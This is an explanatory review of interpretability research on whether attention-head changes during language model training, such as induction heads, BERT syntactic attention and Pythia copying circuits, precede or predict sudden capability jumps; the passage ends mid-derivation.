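# Attention changes before multi-step reasoning appears in language models, and whether they can predict capability jumps

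## What is an attention pattern, and what counts as a capability jump?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. Developers train it on large amounts of text by adjusting its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it gives higher probabilities to the words that followed. Averaged over all text, its predictions improve fairly smoothly during training, but individual abilities often don't. For example, a small model may fail for thousands of training steps to continue a sequence it has just seen, then do it correctly in the next saved copy of the model.

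Several research groups have seen changes around capability jumps in attention, the mechanism through which a model draws on earlier words when it predicts the next one. If those changes reliably came first, they could serve as a warning. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why a warning would matter for safety in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks. When a little more training can bring a new and possibly hazardous capability, tests on a half-trained model offer little assurance about the finished one. Most of the evidence so far comes from simple abilities in small models, especially copying, and may not apply to complex reasoning in large ones.

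### How a head computes its pattern

A language model receives text as tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Nearly all current language models use the transformer, an architecture that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for translation, with a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens for English and German. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (512 in the original), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Because only attention connects one position with another, it is an obvious place to look when a model starts to use something from earlier in the text.

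The attention part of a layer consists of several heads working in parallel, eight in the original design. A head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices, which gives three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To work out what one position receives, the head takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of each position, which yields one score per position. It then turns the scores into weights and uses the weights to add up the values. In the notation of Vaswani and colleagues, with the queries, keys and values of all positions stacked into matrices Q, K and V:

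$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The softmax function exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials, so the weights are positive and sum to 1. $d_k$ is the number of entries in each query and key vector. Dot products of vectors with many entries tend to be large, and large scores push the softmax towards all-or-nothing weights, where the gradients used in training become tiny. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ counteracts this. A model that generates text also uses a mask, which sets the score of every later position to minus infinity and hence its weight to zero, so a prediction can only draw on what has already appeared.

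In a head with $d_k = 4$, the divisor is 2. Early in training the head's matrices are still close to random, so for the three tokens "the old dog", the query at "dog" might give dot products of 0.2, 0 and −0.2 with the keys of "the", "old" and "dog". Halving these gives 0.1, 0 and −0.1. Exponentiating gives 1.105, 1 and 0.905, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30. Real values are vectors, but if each is simplified to a single number, with 1 for "the", 5 for "old" and 3 for "dog", the head's output at "dog" is about 2.9. This is close to the plain average of 3 because the head weights the three tokens almost equally.

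Later in training the matrices have changed, and the dot products are now 0, 8 and 0. Halved and exponentiated they become 1, 54.6 and 1, the weights are 0.02, 0.96 and 0.02, and the output is about 4.9, nearly the value of "old" alone. This head has become a previous-token head, one that attends to (gives most of its weight to) the token immediately before the current one. Its attention pattern is the whole table of weights, with one row for each position:

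| Current token | Weights on the / old / dog, early in training | Weights on the / old / dog, after specialising |
|---|---|---|
| the | 1 / – / – | 1 / – / – |
| old | 0.50 / 0.50 / – | 0.98 / 0.02 / – |
| dog | 0.37 / 0.33 / 0.30 | 0.02 / 0.96 / 0.02 |

The numbers are invented, but the change is typical. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows heads in small language models changing from roughly uniform attention to previous-token and copying patterns.

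An attention pattern is specific to one input. At a given stage of training, a head applies the same matrices to every text, but the resulting table of weights differs from one sentence to another. A report that attention changed during training therefore means that the same text gives different tables at two stages. A large weight may also have little effect. If the value vector for "old" were close to zero, a weight of 0.96 would add almost nothing to the head's output, and even a large output makes no difference unless later layers use it.

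### Training runs and two kinds of jump

Training lowers the loss, a measure of prediction error. At each position in the text, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.1 gives 2.30. The training loss is the average over many tokens. Each training step computes it on a batch of text and adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it.

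To study training afterwards, researchers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model at chosen steps. They may also repeat the run with a different seed, the number that determines the random starting weights and often the order of the data. Much of the work on attention during training uses Pythia, a family of openly published models made for studying how models change as they train. Each run has 154 checkpoints: one at the start, ten at steps that double from 1 to 512, and then one every 1,000 steps until step 143,000. Baherwani and colleagues used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each.

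Discussion of sudden abilities began with comparisons between separate, finished models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) defined an ability as emergent if it "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored near zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then jumped at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models made the same jump at 68 billion. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 model failed, and the first model to beat chance was PaLM, with 540 billion parameters. These numbers are now out of date, and Wei and colleagues noted that such thresholds are not fixed properties of an ability, since better data can lower them.

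A jump can also happen within one training run. The model's size stays the same and the horizontal axis is training time, so a researcher can compare the model's internals just before and just after the change. This is the kind of jump that an attention signal might precede. Baherwani and colleagues give a workable definition. For a prompt with one correct next token, the jump occurs at the first checkpoint where that token is the model's most probable output. In their runs, the timing varied considerably between seeds, and some of the smallest models never reached that point.

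The two kinds of jump are related. In the same experiments, larger models gained abilities earlier on average, and with more of the random seeds. Someone who compares only one finished model per size may therefore see a small model without the ability and a larger one with it, and conclude that the ability requires the larger size, when the small model could have gained it with more training or a different seed.

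### When the scoring makes the jump

Some jumps come from how people score the answers. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, all of which must be right, and a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. It then solves the whole problem with probability $p^{10}$, which is about 11% at p = 0.80, 60% at 0.95, and 90% at 0.99. A modest improvement in each step therefore produces a large jump in the score. The distortion is worse at lower values of p. At p = 0.50, the model gets half the steps right on average but solves only about one problem in a thousand, so it will usually score zero on a test of 200 problems.

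Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, built a general argument on this effect. They started from the observation that loss falls smoothly as models grow. If loss on an answer's tokens falls this way, the probability of getting each token right rises smoothly too. Accuracy on an answer of L tokens is roughly that probability to the power L, so a plot of accuracy against model size shows a long flat stretch followed by a steep climb, although nothing in the models has changed abruptly.

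They tested the idea on the GPT-3 family, with multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. When they scored the same answers by token edit distance instead of accuracy, the jump became a gradual improvement. Token edit distance is the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct an answer. When they kept accuracy but used many more test problems, they found that the small models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, they found that over 92% of the abilities others had listed as emergent appeared under two scoring rules: exact match with the target text, and a multiple-choice grade that gives 1 if the correct option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise. They also produced "emergent" abilities in image-processing networks by choosing suitably harsh scoring rules.

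I'd be hard to deny after this that some published jumps were products of the metric.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge the main limits of their argument. The steps of an answer are not independent. If a model always got either all ten steps right or none, the whole answer would succeed with probability p, the same as a single step, and the steep climb would vanish. They also say they are not claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities. Wei and colleagues had anticipated the argument a year earlier and thought it incomplete, because all-or-nothing scoring can exaggerate an improvement in the quality of the steps but doesn't explain why that quality should suddenly rise above chance.

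The main reply is that some jumps remain when the metric changes. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that scores on two collections of exam questions stayed at chance until the training loss fell to about 2.2, and that the probability of the correct option began to rise at the same point. The Brier score, a squared-error measure that Schaeffer and colleagues had also used, gives weaker evidence of a jump because it was already improving before that threshold. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers on addition from hundreds of random seeds and tested them on numbers longer than those in training. At many model sizes, the runs split into a successful group and a failing group. The split remained when the researchers replaced exact match with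 a continuous score computed from the loss, so a threshold in the scoring cannot explain it.

Continuous scores can also make steady improvement look like a jump. Probability is the exponential of minus the loss, so if the loss on an answer falls steadily from 5 to 4, 3, 2 and 1, the probability rises from 0.7% to 2%, 5%, 14% and 37%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore recommends checking any claimed jump against other metrics, other prompts and separate groups of easy and hard items. According to Barez and colleagues' summary of the dispute, the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not others. The most convincing evidence of a jump within a training run is a sharp drop in the loss on the tokens that need the ability, repeated over several seeds.

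### Reasoning inside the model and on the page

A model can work through the steps of a multi-step problem in two different ways. Suppose a model is asked how many pens Ana has left if she has 3 boxes of 4 pens and gives away 5 pens. It may output "7" as its very next token, without 12 appearing anywhere in the text. If the model computed the answer rather than recalling or guessing it, some earlier layers must have produced an internal equivalent of 12 for later layers to use, a process called internal reasoning.

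The model may instead write a chain of thought, such as "3 times 4 is 12, and 12 minus 5 is 7". The 12 is now a token that heads at later positions can attend to directly. Writing also lets the model do more computation, because each new token gets its own pass through all the layers. Wei and colleagues point out that a task may need at least about as many layers as it has sequential steps, and writing out the solution eases that limit.

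The attention changes to look for therefore depend on whether the reasoning is internal or written out. In internal reasoning, heads in successive layers have to pass on intermediate results that don't appear in the text, while in a chain of thought a head has to find the right earlier line. Grading also differs. An examiner can give credit for "12" in a written solution that ends in a wrong answer. If the model gives only the answer "6", the examiner can grade only its distance from the correct answer, 7, and the error could come from either step.

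### Three meanings of "attention changes first"

In the simplest sense, "before" means that the attention pattern changed at an earlier training step than the ability appeared in the same run. Both times depend on the measure and threshold used. For example, the weight a head puts on the right token might rise in exact proportion to p, the success rate of a single reasoning step, while the researcher scores whole ten-step problems. When p reaches 0.80, the attention pattern is most of the way to its final form, but the score is only p¹⁰, or about 11%. Attention seems to change well before the ability appears, but the gap comes entirely from the scoring. An early attention change is therefore stronger evidence when the behavioural measure is as sensitive as the internal one.

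Spacing between checkpoints matters too. If the pattern and the ability both appear between step 40,000 and step 41,000, and no copy of the model was saved in between, researchers can't tell which came first. Baherwani and colleagues therefore write that the two coincide.

A causal claim needs an intervention, and the obvious one is to disable the head in the finished model and see whether the ability disappears. Barez and colleagues warn that this shows only that the finished model needs the head, not that the head's formation produced the ability. To show that, a researcher has to interfere with the formation itself or transplant the change. Baherwani and colleagues do the latter by patching, which means replacing one internal quantity of a model with its value from another checkpoint. They took attention patterns from the first checkpoint that had the ability, put them into the checkpoint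 before it, and recovered most of the missing performance. This is decent evidence that the earlier checkpoint lacked the necessary attention patterns, although the researchers chose the heads by how much each one helped on the same prompt. It is not evidence that attention changed before the ability appeared. Many changes also come early without causing what follows. For example, models learn the frequencies of common words before almost anything else, so this learning precedes nearly every later ability.

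A forecaster has to fix the signal and the alarm level in advance, apply them to a run whose outcome is still unknown, and raise the alarm early enough for someone to act on it. The signal can be useful without causing the capability jump. If some runs learn everything faster than others, for example, a forecaster might be able to predict when addition will appear from a head that plays no part in it. A change that does cause the ability is no use as a warning if the ability appears within the same thousand steps, because nobody has time to act.

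Little evidence meets this standard. According to Barez and colleagues, nearly all demonstrations that internal changes lead to changes in behaviour are retrospective. Researchers analyse the completed mechanism, derive a measure from it, and apply it to checkpoints saved earlier in training. They already know which heads to watch and that the ability appeared. Someone forecasting during a training run knows neither, and also has to count false alarms from runs in which the ability never appears.

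## Has attention been seen to change before a language model gains an ability?

Attention has been seen to change first, but the clearest case is in BERT, an older kind of language model. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, found that BERT's attention heads began to follow the grammatical links between words shortly before the model improved sharply on grammar tests. In two other studies, attention and ability changed together, so attention gave no advance warning. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied models learning to continue repeated text, and Baherwani and colleagues followed four simple abilities in the Pythia models. All three groups also ran experiments in which changing the attention changed the ability.

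### How two heads copy a sequence

Olsson and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied in-context learning, a model's use of earlier text in the same input to predict what follows. They proposed that most of it comes from pairs of attention heads that continue repeated sequences. If the text contains A followed by B, and A then appears again, the pair makes the model more likely to predict B next.

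One of their examples is the opening of *Harry Potter*, where the phrase "The Dursleys" keeps coming back. The model receives it as four tokens: "The", "D", "urs" and "leys". Suppose the model has read the phrase once and has now reached "urs" for the second time. Two heads in different layers can supply the ending:

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it. At the first "leys" it attends to "urs" and adds information about "urs" to the vector there. That vector now encodes both the token "leys" and the fact that "urs" came before it.
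2. In a later layer, the induction head computes a query from the current token, "urs". Its keys draw on the information that the previous-token head added, so the key at the first "leys" also encodes "urs". The query and this key match, their dot product is large, and most of the weight goes to the first "leys".
3. The induction head's value at that position encodes "leys" itself. The head adds it to the vector at the current position, which raises the probability of "leys" as the next token.

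A standard model with a single layer can't do this. Olsson and colleagues explain that a head computes each score from just two vectors, the one at the current position and the one at the position it might attend to. In the first layer, the vector at "leys" contains nothing about the token before it, so a query for "whatever followed urs" has nothing to match.

The rule works for any A and B, so the researchers could test for it by giving each model a sequence of random tokens followed by the same sequence again. They counted a head as an induction head if it attended to the token that had followed the current one in the first copy and also raised that token's probability. Knowing which words usually go together doesn't help predict random tokens, so a head that passes must be using the repetition.

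Other circuits can produce the same behaviour. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of one in which the first head attends to previous copies of the current token and passes on their position, and the second head shifts that position forward by one. Someone who monitored only previous-token heads could miss this circuit.

### What changed together

To find out when in-context learning develops, Olsson and colleagues compared a model's loss at the 500th token of a passage of ordinary text with its loss at the 50th. A model that uses earlier text well should predict the later token better, so the difference measures how much it gains from 450 more tokens of context. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, because $e^{0.4}\approx 1.5$.

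They tracked this score in 34 transformers, each trained once. Some were small models of one to six layers, and others ranged from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. In models with more than one layer, the difference stayed below 0.15 until about 2.5 billion tokens of training, reached about 0.4 by 5 billion, then stayed roughly constant. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve showed a bump, a short stretch where the loss fell faster than just before or after. One-layer models had no induction heads, no bump and little in-context learning.

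The bump is surprising because the loss averages over all kinds of text, so learning to add numbers, for instance, would barely move it. Predictions for individual tokens suggest that the models were learning to copy from earlier text. During the bump, a model got much better at completing "The Dursleys" when the phrase had already appeared. It got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both previous uses of "Mrs" and the model now expected it again.

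This evidence does not show that attention changes first. Olsson and colleagues describe the heads and the ability as developing at the same point, and they defined the window by how fast in-context learning was improving. For the small models, they had a checkpoint every 50 steps, or about every 50 million tokens, so a long delay would have been visible. For the larger models, they had only 14 or 15 checkpoints, each at roughly twice the step number of the last. Most of these models have checkpoints at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, and only one of these falls inside the window. One checkpoint is not enough to establish the order of events, and Olsson and colleagues call simultaneous change weaker evidence when it rests on so few points.

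### Did the heads produce the ability?

Induction heads and the improvement that appears with them may share a cause. Olsson and colleagues ruled out some obvious candidates. The transition did not coincide with any scheduled change in the training settings, and small models trained only on books also went through it. The researchers could not rule out that the models were learning a more general skill at this point, such as how to chain heads across layers. Induction heads would then be one of several results of that skill, and the others might account for part of the improvement.

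One of their experiments altered the architecture to make induction heads easier to form. In the altered models, each key is a mixture of the key at its own position and the key at the position before:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \bigl(1-\sigma(\alpha)\bigr)\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $k_j$ is the key at position $j$, and $\sigma(\alpha)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. At 0.5, the key at "leys" is half "leys" and half "urs", so an induction head can find it without help from an earlier layer. With this change, one-layer models did acquire in-context learning, and two-layer models acquired it earlier than usual. The heads and the ability again changed together, which is hard to explain if they are unrelated. But the change lets every head easily use pairs of neighbouring tokens, so it may help other mechanisms too.

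The researchers also removed heads one at a time from small models, both partway through training and after it. In small models that had only attention and no feed-forward parts, almost all in-context learning depended on induction heads, from the start of the transition to the end of training. Feed-forward parts make such removals harder to interpret, and the researchers did not run this test on the larger models. The evidence that induction heads cause in-context learning is therefore strong for very small models and mostly correlational for large ones. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) still called the shared timing an "interesting coincidence" and wrote that researchers knew relatively little about how these heads emerge.

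Later work has narrowed the claim that induction heads explain most in-context learning, which includes few-shot learning, where a model learns a task from a few examples in the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, removed heads from 12 language models and found that few-shot performance depends mainly on function-vector heads instead, especially in the larger models. These heads output an encoding of the task that the examples demonstrate, such as giving the opposite of a word, rather than copying a token. Many of them were induction heads earlier in training.

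This makes induction heads more interesting as a possible early signal, because the appearance of heads that copy now and encode tasks later would be an attention change that comes before a more advanced ability. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that copying makes the later mechanism easier to learn. However, they found only that many function-vector heads were induction heads earlier in training. A forecaster would also need to know how many induction heads become function-vector heads, and how long they take.

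The timing of attention changes may follow rules. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified transformer on a minimal copying task and finds that the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the input length. Doubling the length should make the head take about four times as long to appear. Large language models are trained under more complex conditions, so the formula doesn't predict when a head will appear in a real training run.

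### Grammar in BERT: attention first

Chen and colleagues come closest to showing that attention changes first. They studied BERT, which learns by filling in hidden tokens using the words on both sides of each gap, whereas the models discussed so far learn by predicting the next token. They trained the 12-layer version on Wikipedia and books, with 15% of tokens hidden at random, and repeated the training with three different seeds.

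Chen and colleagues wanted to know whether attention heads follow syntax, the grammatical links between words. In "the bird builds ugly nests", "ugly" modifies "nests", and "nests" is the object of "builds". Some heads in a trained BERT specialise in one type of link, such as the link between adjectives and their nouns or between verbs and their objects. For each type, they took the head that tracked it best and counted how often a word's strongest attention link joined it to its grammatical partner, using newspaper text with known grammatical structure.

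They measured the ability with BLiMP, a test with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Each pair has an acceptable sentence and a slightly altered, unacceptable one, such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The model gets a pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher score, so guessing would get 50% of pairs right.

Both measures rose suddenly, and the researchers defined the start of each rise in the same way. For a measure $f$ and a spacing of $\Delta$ steps, the break is the step $t$ at which the following expression is largest:

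$$\bigl[f(t+\Delta)-f(t)\bigr]-\bigl[f(t)-f(t-\Delta)\bigr]$$

This is the gain over the next stretch of training minus the gain over the previous one. If accuracy at five evenly spaced checkpoints were 55, 56, 57, 64 and 70%, the break would be at the third, because accuracy rises one point just before it and seven points just after. This definition avoids unfairly comparing the first sign of one change with the completion of another.

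In all three runs, the loss dropped steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. At the start of the drop, the heads' agreement with grammatical links rose sharply and then levelled off. The BLiMP score began to rise steeply after that, while the loss was still falling. When the researchers replaced both measures with continuous ones, such as the amount of attention on the correct word, the jumps remained, so strict scoring cannot have created them.

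On this evidence, attention changed before the model succeeded on BLiMP, but other measures improved at the same time as attention changed. The loss was falling, and so were errors on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks for which researchers first give the model some extra training.

The gap was also small, since both breaks fell within a drop that lasted roughly 10,000 steps, in runs planned to last a million. The researchers also define a break using measurements taken after it. With their example spacing of 5,000 steps, someone watching the run live could not calculate the change in slope until 5,000 steps after the break, and by then the grammar score might already be climbing.

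Five BERT runs from another project, MultiBERTs, have public intermediate checkpoints. Attention and grammar both improved within the first 20,000 steps of these runs, which is consistent with attention changing first, but the checkpoints are too far apart to confirm the order. The evidence for that order therefore comes only from the three runs that Chen and colleagues trained and variations on them.

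### Interfering with BERT's attention during training

Those variations are what make the study more than an observation about timing. Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss that penalised attention between grammatically linked words, or rewarded it in other runs. The model then had to balance this term against its normal task. After 100,000 steps, averaged over three seeds, the results were as follows:

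| Attention to grammatical links | Loss on hidden words (lower is better) | BLiMP | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

With the penalty on throughout training, grammatical ability never rose suddenly. Chen and colleagues conclude that the attention structure is necessary for handling complex grammar. It does seem necessary for the sudden rise, but a score of 0.67 is still well above guessing, and they acknowledge that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of the grammar. Their penalty may also have removed more than syntax. Grammatically linked words are often next to each other, and the penalised models no longer gave most of their attention to nearby words, which could explain some of the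 lost grammatical ability.

Shifting the timing gives better evidence that the rise in grammar scores depends on the attention change. When the researchers made the attention change happen earlier or later, grammar scores still rose after it. If both had only been following a shared schedule, such as the number of training steps completed, the scores would have risen at their usual time.

Penalizing syntactic attention for only the first 3,000 steps gave the model a slightly lower loss than the untreated one, although the advantage faded with longer training. Chen and colleagues think that two strategies for predicting hidden words compete early in training, one relying on grammatical neighbours and the other on words from further away in the text. Under the penalty, the loss showed an early break at about 6,000 steps, which they attribute to the second strategy. When they lifted the penalty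 before then, syntactic attention appeared sooner than usual and its jump was larger, but when they waited much longer, the jump never came. The worst time to lift the penalty was during the early break.

The rewarded models are a reason for caution about using attention to predict ability. Their attention heads followed grammatical links more closely than those of the untreated models, yet they scored no better on grammar and much worse on everything else. Their grammar scores also began to rise before syntactic attention had levelled off. Chen and colleagues infer that syntactic attention may only need to reach some threshold, beyond which more of it doesn't help.

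Across the 25 finished models in MultiBERTs, which differ only in their seeds, Chen and colleagues found no significant correlation between how well a model's heads followed grammar and either its BLiMP score or its loss. This does not contradict the experiments, because the correlation could be absent if the ability only requires the structure to pass a threshold and all 25 models had passed it. Still, the strength of the attention structure in a finished model is a poor guide to its ability. If the structure has any predictive value, it probably lies in when the structure appears.

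### Four abilities in Pythia

With one run per model in one study and three in the other, neither Olsson's group nor Chen's could say much about how far the timing varies by chance. Baherwani and colleagues could, with their ten seeds per model size. They tested four abilities:

- **Copying.** The prompt contains a string that runs from 1 to 9 and then repeats it up to 8. The model should continue with 9.
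- **In-context repetition.** The word piece "atten" has appeared before, followed by "tion". When "atten" appears again, the model should supply "tion", which is the standard job of an induction head.
- **Pattern completion.** The model should supply the next entry in a numbered list.
- **Indirect object identification.** After a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should choose "Mary".

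Copying appeared early, even in the smaller models, though some runs of those models never learned it. All ten seeds learned it at 160 million and 410 million parameters. Choosing the right name was harder, and most seeds often could not do it even at about 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2. A forecast based only on size and training time would miss these differences between seeds, so a signal from inside the particular run could improve it.

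In each case, the probability of the right token rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints, and attention heads changed in the same interval. In the example with names, one head at the end of the sentence had put much of its attention weight on "John", the wrong name, then moved most of that weight to "Mary". Because the plots show probability rather than loss, they may exaggerate how sharp the rise was.

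### What transplanting attention can establish

In the patching experiment, attention patterns from after the jump restored most of the missing performance one checkpoint earlier. The experiment changed only the attention weights and left the values and feed-forward parts as they were. The researchers transplanted the patterns of up to 16 heads at once, and using more heads gave a larger effect, so the ability did not depend on a single head.

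The experiment suggests that attention was holding the earlier model back, and that the model already had most of the other things it needed. In artificial tasks with a known correct attention pattern, Baherwani and colleagues also sped up learning by steering attention towards that pattern.

The same result is evidence against a long warning period. Replacing the earlier checkpoint's attention patterns with later ones made a large difference, which would not have happened if the necessary patterns had already been fully in place. At least part of the attention change therefore happened in the same interval as the jump. The patterns could have begun to form earlier, and a sensitive measure might detect that.

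Most of the transition that Olsson and colleagues saw could fit between two Pythia checkpoints 1,000 steps apart. The whole transition lasted about 2.5 billion tokens. When Baherwani and colleagues trained their own models on the Pythia recipe, 5,000 steps took 10 billion tokens, so 1,000 steps take about 2 billion.

Baherwani and colleagues chose the heads in hindsight, since ranking them required a checkpoint that already had the ability. Many of the heads with the largest effects were becoming attention sinks, which put most of their weight on the first token regardless of the text. The researchers removed these from the ranking to concentrate on patterns they could interpret. That is reasonable for explaining how a model copies, but the patterns in their examples are only part of what changed.

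The heads that matter also depend on the prompt. In the 410-million-parameter models, the researchers compared the top 16 heads for different copying prompts. On average, two prompts shared 6 of their 16 heads, compared with the one or two expected by chance. The overlap ranged from 10 heads in one seed to 2 in another. Different prompts for the same task also crossed the threshold at different times. The point at which a model "learned to copy" therefore depends partly on which prompt the researchers picked. A monitor built around the heads for one prompt might respond late, or not at all, to another.

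All of these abilities, such as supplying a repeated word or the right name, are much simpler than solving a problem that takes several steps, and the largest Pythia model in the study has fewer than half a billion parameters. Baherwani and colleagues say they don't know whether the results hold for larger models or more sophisticated abilities.

The poor time resolution would be easier to fix. In a separate experiment, the same researchers trained 160-million-parameter models from four seeds and tested them for these abilities every ten steps, or about every 20 million tokens. They were checking whether training briefly on artificial sequences, before any ordinary text, would make the abilities appear earlier. In-context repetition tended to appear earlier, but pattern completion did not do so consistently, and with four seeds they drew no firm conclusion. Measuring the attention heads every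 ten steps as well would show whether attention starts to change before the models' answers do.

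## Why does performance stay flat while attention is still being learned?

In small models trained on artificial tasks, performance stays flat because a model can't compute the right answer until its attention heads pick out the right tokens, and attention that is only partly right barely helps. Attention is also slow to learn because, early in training, the rest of the network can't yet use the right token, so giving that token more weight does little to reduce the loss.

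Artificial tasks are useful here because researchers know in advance which tokens each answer depends on. They usually don't know this for ordinary text, which limits how far the results apply to large language models.

### A task with a known attention pattern

Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained small transformers on a task called moving-window sum. The model reads 16 random numbers between 1 and 16, followed by a separator, and has to output 16 numbers. The first output copies the first input. Each later output is the sum of two neighbouring inputs modulo 17, meaning the remainder after division by 17:

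$$y_1 = x_1, \qquad y_i = (x_{i-1}+x_i) \bmod 17 \quad \text{for } i \ge 2$$

If the inputs begin 5, 14, 9, the outputs begin 5, 2, 6, because 5 + 14 = 19 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 17, and 14 + 9 = 23 leaves 6. For the third output, the model needs to attend only to the 14 and the 9.

A transformer with one layer and one head can solve this task perfectly. Gopalani and Hu trained it on 256 new sequences at every step, so it could not improve by memorising old ones. They also left out the softmax, because earlier work had attributed plateaus to it. Without the softmax, attention weights can be negative and don't have to sum to 1. Models with the softmax behaved similarly but had a longer plateau.

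To track how close the head was to the correct pattern, they defined an attention progress measure:

$$\text{APM}=\frac{\sum_{(i,j)\in\Omega}|A_{ij}|}{\sum_{(i,j)}|A_{ij}|}$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the weight on token $j$ when the model computes output $i$, and $\Omega$ is the set of correct pairs. The measure is the share of all attention, ignoring signs, that falls on the correct positions. Here is an invented example with three inputs, with the correct positions in bold:

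| Output | Weight on x₁ | Weight on x₂ | Weight on x₃ | All other positions (ignoring signs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | **0.4** | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| y₂ | **0.2** | **0.3** | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| y₃ | −0.4 | **0.1** | **0.2** | 0.3 |

The bold weights sum to 1.2 and all the weights sum to 3.0, so the measure is 0.4. In the full task, a head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.08.

### What happens during the plateau

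During training, the attention measure rose gradually from near 0 to near 0.8, whereas the loss stayed almost flat and then dropped suddenly. Between steps 50 and 150, the attention measure increased noticeably while the loss barely fell.

The loss barely reflects this progress, partly because of the task's arithmetic. Suppose the head has found only one of the two numbers it needs. The other number could be anything from 1 to 16, so the model can rule out only one of the 17 possible sums. That lowers the best achievable loss on the output from about 2.83 to 2.77, so the answers can be hardly better than guesses even when the head is halfway to the right pattern.

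The model soon learned to get the first output right, which only requires copying. For the rest, it tended to repeat the same number. In correct answers, about 6% of neighbouring outputs are equal, but in the model's answers the figure rose to about 80% within roughly 50 steps.

The model's hidden states, the vectors inside it at each position, also became nearly parallel. Their average cosine similarity reached about 0.95 (1 means the vectors point in the same direction). Nearly parallel vectors lead to nearly identical predictions, which fits the repetitive output. The vectors became parallel only after passing through the attention layer, probably because a head that hasn't learned to select tokens gives every position much the same mixture. The repetition and the similarity between vectors both began to fade as the attention measure rose, before the loss dropped.

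Gopalani and Hu found similar symptoms in real language models. In OLMo-2, an openly published model with 7 billion parameters, the average similarity fell from about 0.93 at training step 150 to 0.43 by step 600. This drop happens too early in training to help much in predicting when a particular later ability will arrive. Gopalani and Hu did not compute the attention progress measure for these models.

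### Changing attention during training

To test whether slow attention learning causes the plateau, Gopalani and Hu multiplied the attention weights on the correct positions by a constant in some runs. In others, they froze parts of a fully trained model and retrained the rest from a random start.

| Change to training | Effect on the plateau |
|---|---|
| Correct attention weights multiplied by 10 | Shorter |
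| Correct attention weights multiplied by 0.2 or 0.5 | Much longer |
| Finished attention and embeddings supplied | No significant plateau |
| Finished feed-forward part supplied | Plateau remains |
| Finished embeddings and output layer supplied | Plateau remains |

Embeddings are the vectors that represent tokens when they enter the model. The run with finished attention also needed finished embeddings, because queries and keys depend on them. Finished embeddings without finished attention didn't remove the plateau, so the attention weights must have removed it.

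Since boosting the correct weights also sped up learning, this is good evidence that attention was the bottleneck in this task.

The measure is much less useful for prediction, because it requires knowing the final attention pattern in advance. For moving-window sum, that pattern follows from the definition of the task. For a counting task with a two-layer model, Gopalani and Hu measured progress only in the first layer, because only that layer consistently ended up with a clear pattern, which they could know only after training.

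### Why attention learns slowly at first

Gopalani and Hu did not explain why attention takes so long to learn. *The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) gives an answer for a simpler model. Sparse attention puts nearly all its weight on a few tokens.

In their task, the input is a sequence of $T$ random vectors with $d$ entries each, and only the last vector matters. The correct output is the last vector multiplied by a fixed matrix $W^*$, which the model has to learn. The model has one attention score $a_t$ for each position, which does not depend on the content, and a matrix $W$:

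$$y = W \sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{softmax}(a)_t\, x_t$$

It therefore has to learn both where to look and what to do with what it finds. All scores start equal and $W$ starts at zero. Under some simplifying assumptions, two numbers describe the whole of training: $w$, which measures how far $W$ has moved towards $W^*$, and $\Delta a$, the score of the last vector minus the score of any other. The attention on the last vector is

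$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1+(T-1)e^{-\Delta a}}$$

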